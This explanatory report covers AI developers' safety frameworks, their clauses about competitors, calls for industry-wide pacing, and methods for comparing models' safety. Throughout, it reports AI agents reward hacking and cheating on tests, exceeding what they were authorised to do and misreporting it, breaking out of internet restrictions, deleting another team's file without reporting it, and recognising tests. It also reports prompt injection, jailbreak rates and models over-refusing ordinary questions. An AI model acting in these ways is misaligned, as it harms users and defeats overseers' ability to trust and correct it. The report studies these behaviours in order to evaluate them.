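Some developers address this problem in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer produces a model with high or critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these conditions may have changed.

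Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in its 2024 and 2025 versions. It applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, but it would not have to stay safer than the rival. Version 3, from February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

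Google's framework of February 2025 states that some protections achieve much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on what the others do. Competitors also matter under Meta's framework from the same month, because a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it can hardly do if a competitor's model already enables it.

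The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for misuse, since a blocked attacker can turn to a service with weaker safeguards, but not for loss of control, where a rival's carelessness doesn't make anyone else's model less dangerous. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering theirs by citing each other, but it still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above the weakest developer's. The company that would save money by lowering its safeguards also judges whether the conditions for doing so hold.

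### Holding back in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within what the user had authorised and of reporting its own actions.

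This is evidence that a leading developer can hold back without a law requiring it. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, so the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product. A flaw that harmed only outsiders would be a harder test of a developer's restraint.

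OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, at what it called a real competitive cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch. That pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by six weeks, without any incident to prompt it. Only the companies know how much these delays hurt them. Both also acted while their main rival publicly favoured slowing down, and the 2019 analysis suggests that restraint is easiest under that condition.

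### The case for rules that bind everyone

Many people who build AI models doubt that restraint by individual companies will be enough. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed a government because no single employer could do what they wanted. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared unchecked acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers had to coordinate to survive it (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

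Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could be a small version of something much worse. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had had milder incidents itself, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

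Amodei's plan separates what one company can do alone from what requires others. In the first step, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires all the frontier companies in democratic countries to take part, and parts of it need government support to be legal. The third requires agreements with authoritarian governments. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had developed the plan into an outline for legislation, with required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

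OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers proving their safeguards at each threshold. They wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. One possible metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that it is hard to compare between companies, 凤凰网 reports. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

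There are reasons to distrust AI companies' calls for a common slowdown. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked for it to slow down. Slowing every company down would tend to preserve its lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. These are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules, but they don't weaken the argument that a rule should bind all of them, since even a self-interested company would rather be careful if its rivals had to be.

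### Safety without a law

Amodei thinks competition can also push standards up. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", other companies copy a careful developer's methods or match its practices to keep their staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

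Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting trick but suspects that some candidates tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. He also considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, so it would not be enough for every developer to match them. A company has the most influence on the others when it is in the lead, so it has to keep racing.

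Other industries offer better evidence that private pressure can work. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s, and makers of electrical goods came to need its label to sell their products, mostly without a law requiring it. In 2004 the big payment card companies agreed on a common security standard and required merchants by contract to follow it. In both cases the organisations demanding safety were the ones that paid when it failed. A business that buys an AI agent also bears the loss if the agent deletes its files, so it will pay for a more reliable one, but it does not bear the loss if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. An insurer would have reason to demand safeguards against such an attack only if the developer were liable for the damage, and a large enough disaster could exceed what any developer or insurer could pay.

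Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread through the AI industry this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months, and Google followed the next spring. Governments then helped through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to have a framework, but no law required one. Each company still decided how strict to make its own. Clauses about competitors also spread, and by April 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all reserved some right to do less if their competitors did less.

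## How much do developers differ in the safety of their models and practices?

Evidence from late 2026 gives little reason to judge one developer by another. In one set of tests, the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated ranged from less than 1% to more than 60%. Some companies let outsiders test their models before release and publish many of the results, while others do neither. Models from the same company can also differ a lot.

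### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It records how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One of these measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI's agents were reward hacking when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished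 without reporting this. A model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
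| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating scores among the 20 models all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer is some guide to how an agent will behave, but it is a poor guide for Google's models, which vary widely. Over 100 tasks like these, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once, one on Google's Gemini 4 Neon about eight times, and one on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times. The gap between the two Google models is much larger than the gap between Neon and Astra. Even Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which date from the same month, differ more than Neon and Astra do.

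The gap between companies looks bigger in proportional terms. Neon's rate is ten times Astra's, while Flash's is about eight times Neon's. But Astra's rate is so low that it may come from one or two runs, so any ratio based on it is unreliable.

Twenty-five scenarios is also a small sample. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer could probably find and fix, while the second is slightly untrustworthy at everything. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between the two Anthropic models at 4.1% and Neon at 8.0% could easily be chance, though the difference between Neon and Grok 4.7 could not.

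Scores also change with each release. Anthropic's fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and xAI's next model could do much better than Grok 4.7, or worse. The tracker covers only released models, so it leaves out any that a company uses only internally or withholds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is therefore little guide to what other models OpenAI was running at the time.

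Other tests make the best developers look less exceptional. The UK's AISI gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August, another British evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest scores in Gray Swan's test, although the agents in August must have used earlier models.

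Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and checked every run. When not told to avoid cheating, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, at first briefly and then with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of these instructions.

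Nearly every model will cheat on some task, and how often depends heavily on the task and the instructions. A change of wording that cuts cheating by three quarters has an effect as large as many of the gaps between developers. Gray Swan's ranking is still informative because every model faced the same scenarios, but the percentages don't apply to other tasks.

The ranking also changes with the hazard. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. On biological misuse, attempts to break the safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time against Astra and 6.2% of the time against Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 72% chance against Neon. Astra's safeguards are better,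 but neither model's safeguards would stop a persistent attacker whose account stayed open.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another comparison on the same day as Gray Swan's. It combines four public tests with a new one, and rewards models that refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could score well and still delete another team's files, even when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. Buyers and regulators therefore have to decide which hazard matters before they judge which developer is safest.

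Gray Swan has some financial interest in the results because it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It publishes the full data for each model and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

### Who tests, and who publishes

Practices are harder to score than behaviour. The most ambitious attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a company survey up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts gave grades from A to F. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

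| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Biological risk tests published | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No | No public record |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No public record |
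| Mistral | F | No | No | No public record |

Four companies had all three practices, four had none, and xAI was in between. Yet xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies without a framework or published biological tests. The main reason is xAI's failing grade for current harms, where the experts criticised its Grok model over reports that it had mass-produced sexual images of children. That is a good reason to mark a company down, but the overall grade combines very different matters, so the individual columns are more useful for finding out whether a developer tests for biological risk. For example, one indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures the company's opinions more than how careful it is.

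A company can also get a low grade because it disclosed little. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and xAI did not answer the survey, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition. Some of them may run tests they haven't disclosed. This makes little practical difference to a government, which can't rely on safety work it can't see. Chinese companies are a special case because they answer to their own regulators and make fewer voluntary commitments.

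The four companies that allowed outside testing did so on different terms. OpenAI's testing was the broadest. For GPT-5.5, it used SecureBio, the UK's AISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI) and several others. At least one tester had continuous access for two to three weeks, and OpenAI offered versions without refusal training or filters. Google offered access for the same length of time and switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the index lists only the UK's AISI, which tested hacking ability and signs of misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims its developer didn't intend). Meta ranks two places below OpenAI but was more careful about the order of testing and use. Its eight outside firms finished their tests before it put the model into broad internal use, while OpenAI's testers finished only after that point.

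Even these four limit what is published about outside tests. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about them, and Google writes its own summaries of the findings. Anthropic lets testers of its models publish after it has reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

The weaknesses are more uniform than the strengths. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its model in the index. Such a trial compares people who attempt a dangerous task with the model's help to people who attempt it without, and probably provides the best available evidence of how much the model adds. Anthropic had run trials on an earlier model, and an outside laboratory had included an older Google model in one. The institute also found no company that had hired independent experts to check its dangerous-capability tests and the conclusions it drew from them. Finding these weaknesses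 at one developer is therefore some evidence that the others share them.

Rankings also change between editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in about half a year, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The top companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if they came near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Every model in the index now has a successor or is likely to get one soon, so the findings about practices will stay relevant longer than those about particular models.

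### One biological threshold at three companies

The five companies with frameworks set their danger thresholds differently. Biological weapons offer the best comparison, because all five companies test for them and several use the same virology questions from SecureBio.

Anthropic has one threshold for help with producing known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed the lower threshold, so it required strong protections. It was satisfied that the model had not passed the higher one.

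OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High because it beat the baselines on some tests of knowledge. OpenAI judged it to be below Critical because it scored below preset numerical thresholds on tests of laboratory work and biological design.

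Google's first level covers models that could significantly help attackers with low to medium resources, and it sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below both. The model gave highly accurate and usable information, but its instructions for the critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough.

Anthropic and Google describe rather similar evidence. Anthropic's expert testers found that Opus 4.7 was very good at combining published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach, and that its protocols lacked depth. They had to steer it heavily even to get close to a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger, while Google concluded that it was not yet present.

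A hypothetical fourth model might answer questions about a pathogen accurately but leave gaps at the hardest steps. Under Google's reasoning, it would probably fall below the threshold. Under Anthropic's, it would get strong protections as a precaution, and under OpenAI's, it would count as High if it did well enough on the knowledge tests. The model would be equally dangerous in each case, but Google waits for evidence that a model can do enough to reach the threshold, while Anthropic acts unless it has evidence that the model can't.

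The companies did not run identical tests, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may really have been less capable than the other two. Google may also protect a model that is below its threshold. But labels such as "below the threshold" can't be compared between companies, and a law that only made each company follow its own framework would require different protections for similar models.

Meta's framework further complicates comparison because its final rating takes safeguards into account. Meta rated its Muse Spark model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. A reader who saw only the second rating might think Muse Spark was less capable than GPT-5.5, though Meta and OpenAI had reached much the same view of their underlying models.

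The frameworks differ even more on hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, and Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the level above it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 extensively for hacking ability, but its policy had no formal threshold for it. Most thresholds in all five frameworks are qualitative, which leaves the final decision to the company's judgement.

### How closely outsiders have looked

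Outside testers can measure a released model without much help from its developer, but they have a much harder time checking how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. That speedup matters because it leaves less time to test each model and strengthen its safeguards.

In the spring, Anthropic itself decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. One reason was that the company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace at which its models improved. The other was that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer based this second judgement on talking to employees and watching their work.

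Later in the year Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

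The estimate covers clearly specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. Research also involves choosing problems and noticing which results matter, and those skills may be improving more slowly.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible concern, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be useful to any rival. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the central estimate, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

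No other developer seems to have had a public review like METR's at Anthropic, which dealt with the company's general rate of progress. The closest case is at OpenAI, where a review followed an accident and dealt with what had gone wrong. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists this review as an independent assessment of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood, an AI safety research group, dated August 26. OpenAI has also used METR to examine risks from automated research and loss of control, though not directly for GPT-5.5. There is no sign of an outside review of similar depth at Google, Meta or xAI.

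This gap makes it risky to compare companies by their known faults. Anthropic let a reviewer check its August report, which is how the public knows that the report understated the acceleration. The same error at a company that admits no reviewers would stay hidden, and that company would look better as a result. Anthropic also had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so there is no good reason to assume that less open companies describe their progress more accurately.

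## Why is it hard to test competing models on equal terms?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some of its filters to allow the tests. But OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". It had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own models far better.

A score depends partly on the model and partly on the testing method. When two models score differently, the cause may be the prompts, the filters, the choice of questions, the grader or chance. Repeating the test reduces only the effect of chance.

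### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were best at sticking to an operator's instructions when a user argued against them, while o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, that tempted a model to break a promise, fake a result or do badly on purpose, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

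*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's half, describes thousands of simulated conversations, a set of hand-built scenarios and, for each model, 50 open-ended investigations of about 100 turns. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons or terrorist attacks. Anthropic's tests therefore did not clearly show which company was safer, and neither did OpenAI's.

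### Prompts, tools and budgets

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do, including writing prompts, providing tools, and adding training and computing time. Suppose model X solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts at $1 per attempt, while model Y solves it in 20% of attempts at $5 per attempt. With one attempt each, Y looks twice as capable. With $10 each, X gets ten attempts and has a 65% chance of at least one success, while Y gets two attempts and has a 36% chance.

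"Equal budgets" could mean equal attempts or equal money, and the two can give opposite rankings. Another rule of fairness is best effort, where the tester does whatever works best for each model, even if one gets more work than the other. Equal money suits questions about what an ordinary user gets for a given price. Best effort is better for testing dangerous capabilities, because a serious attacker will adapt to the model, and a tester who gives up early makes it look safer than it is. But with best effort, nobody knows when to stop, and testers are better at bringing out the abilities of models they use every day.

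Equal conditions can also hide a protection that customers have. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra set of instructions that ranks above the user's, but Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. When OpenAI put it back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Settings can also affect results in ways few testers would have guessed. In the same test, Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning switched off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin.

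Anthropic had similar trouble. Most of its tests used a text format that didn't follow the recommended practice for OpenAI's interface, which may have held back OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because, as VentureBeat reports, the model didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools support best.

The best available remedy is to measure each model at several budgets and publish the whole curve, along with the prompts and tools. The developer can propose a set-up for its own model, as long as the tester can try others. If one model stays ahead at every budget, the ranking is fairly secure. If the curves cross, as they do for X and Y, the ranking depends on the budget. OpenAI also wanted more standardised testing software, and thought independent evaluators such as the UK's AISI and its American counterpart were particularly useful here.

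### Access and versions

Suppose a tester asks two models 100 questions about dangerous biology. Developer A supplies a version without safeguards, which answers 60 correctly. Developer B offers only its public service, which refuses 75 questions and answers 15 of the remaining 25 correctly. B's model seems much less capable because it gives a quarter as many correct answers, yet both models are right 60% of the time when they answer. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because B's filters probably block the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

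Testers should therefore compare models without safeguards to each other, and public services to each other. If a developer won't supply a version without safeguards, testers should leave that result blank. Open-weight models are easier to test this way because testers can remove the safeguards without asking the developer. In the 2025 exchange, the companies relaxed some external filters but kept the refusals they had trained into the models, so the results don't show the models' full capabilities or what customers would have encountered.

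Models and filters also change while testers are writing up their results. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, so when it published its half of the exchange on August 27, Anthropic hadn't tested OpenAI's newest model. If a tester measures one company's model in October and another's in December, the gap between the results includes two months of progress by the second company.

It helps to test all the models in the same week and to record the exact version and filter settings. Testers can also rerun one old open-weight model in every round. Its parameters stay the same, so if its score moves more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

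### Who writes the questions

OpenAI built one of its tests from conversations in which its own testers had talked particular OpenAI models into disobeying instructions, then replayed those conversations to Claude. This selection makes those OpenAI models look worse by comparison. For example, two equally robust models might each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the first model fails every time and the second fails about 10% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses and don't always fail the same prompt twice, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but it still favors the model that wasn't used to select the prompts.

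Claude's win on this test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the Claude models also did well at the related skill of keeping a password secret. The tie on the 13 scenarios is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's researchers and an outside group had developed nearly all of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, so OpenAI's models could have a real advantage despite the tie.

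The bias can also favour the company that wrote the test, because a developer that has used a test for a year has probably fixed most of the problems it found. 李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, raised this problem at a conference on September 15, 2026. Musk argued that companies can't be trusted to assess their own models, that a model optimised for particular tests may only learn to pass them, and that competitors should therefore test each other's models before release.

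Pooling questions from several developers and reporting the results separately for each developer's questions is better than swapping tests. If each company's models do best on its own questions, the overall ranking depends mostly on whose questions are in the pool.

Leaked questions also distort test scores. Suppose a model would normally get half of a test right, but a fifth of the questions and answers were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises from 50% to 60%. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is if the test measures refusals. Testers can detect leaks by writing new questions of similar difficulty and checking whether the score drops. Musk also wants companies to publish their testing tools, which would let outsiders find mistakes in them, though the questions would have to stay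 private.

### Who marks the answers

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. OpenAI's main jailbreak test took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap.

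In one case, a landlord who didn't want families or disabled people as tenants asked what to say to them instead. The grader counted Sonnet 4's blunt refusal as a success. It counted Opus 4's response as a failure, even though Opus 4 listed only lawful criteria, such as credit history, and explained what fair housing law requires. Such grading errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models.

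Small grading errors matter a lot when real failures are rare. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time, and the grader wrongly marks 2% of one model's safe answers as failures and 5% of the other's. The measured failure rates would be about 3% and 6%. More runs would make these figures more precise but would not correct them. People therefore need to check a sample of answers from every model and correct for the errors they find. Using graders from several companies also helps. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which may have favoured models that write like Claude.

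A model may also appear safe in a test because it is incompetent. OpenAI noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted jailbreaks translated into languages such as Guaraní, apparently because they hadn't understood them. In Anthropic's sabotage tests, the Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were generally better agents. After Anthropic allowed for this difference, o4-mini looked relatively good at sabotage. A safety score is easier to interpret alongside the model's score on harmless tasks of the same kind.

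### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This makes any safety result less certain, and it distorts comparisons if some models recognise tests more often than others. UK AISI made its test environment realistic enough that models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in it from real use. But when researchers asked them to, the models could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves, so a more realistic environment is a partial remedy. Monitoring after release can provide a check, because a model that behaves much worse in real use than in tests has probably been treating the two differently.

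### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a model completes 200 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The test therefore can't rule out failure rates below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs without a failure, and call it the rule of three.

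Comparing two models takes many more runs. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs needed for each model is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300 runs per model.

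| True failure rates | Runs per model to tell them apart | Failure-free runs to show that one model is below the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 30 |
| 4% and 8% | 550 | 75 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 30,000 |

The gap in the 4% and 8% row is close to the one between Anthropic's newest models and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's cheating test, which was too small to show whether those models really differ.

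Ranking several developers takes even more runs. Five models make ten pairs, and if all five are equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level produces at least one false difference about 29% of the time. The simplest correction keeps that chance at 5% for the whole ranking, but it raises the number of runs needed per model from 2,300 to about 3,900.

These figures assume that every run is independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. OpenAI ran each model 1,300 times, but on only 13 scenarios. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. With 100 runs per scenario and a modest ρ of 0.1, 1,300 runs provide only as much information as about 119 independent ones. OpenAI found that results varied strongly between scenarios,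 so a few of them could dominate the average. Testers with a budget for 1,300 runs would usually learn more from running 130 scenarios ten times each, though good scenarios are expensive to build.

This method can't measure the most severe failures. Suppose one model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000 and another in one out of 100,000. In a test of ordinary size, with 1,000 runs for each model, neither will do anything disastrous about nine times in ten. If customers then give each model a million tasks a day, the first will cause about 100 disasters daily and the second about ten.

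Testers can partly get around this by splitting the failure into steps. If a disaster happens only when an agent attempts something forbidden and a monitor also misses it, 300 clean runs on each step put each rate below 1%. Multiplying the two gives a rate below 0.01%, which would take 30,000 clean runs to show directly. But this works only if the steps fail independently, and a situation strange enough to confuse the agent may confuse the monitor too. Testers can also look for milder versions of the failure, which are more common, or search for prompts that cause it. A search can prove that the failure is possible, but it can't measure how often customers will encounter it.

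### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have tried to agree on methods before comparing developers' models. Their AI safety institutes formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has held three joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, a single-model trial led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes before the network's first meeting in November 2024. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

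The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity.

The institutes put together 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's data or money to a stranger. In a third group, the danger was that the agent would be careless. For example, it had to post messages from a file, one of which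 included a password.

A large closed model and a smaller open-weight model acted as agents. Two other models graded them, and people who knew the languages then made the final judgement. The institutes counted how often each grading model disagreed with the people. This is a good check on grading errors, although the people could see the models' verdicts and may have been influenced by them. One of the grading models officially supported only English.

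The rules for passing show how hard it is to separate safety from skill. An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it, but failed if it refused a harmless task that contained a hidden instruction. In the carelessness group, it also failed if it couldn't work the tools. An unskilled agent that never leaked anything could therefore get a poor safety score, which matters when comparing a large model with a small one.

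Seah and colleagues don't name the models they tested, and they say their main concern was methods rather than results. The exercise was also too small to rank the models. A model that passed all 158 tasks in one language could still have a true failure rate of 1.9%. Most of the tasks came from public collections, so the models may have seen them in training, although Kenya contributed ten new ones.

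### Attempts at a second exchange

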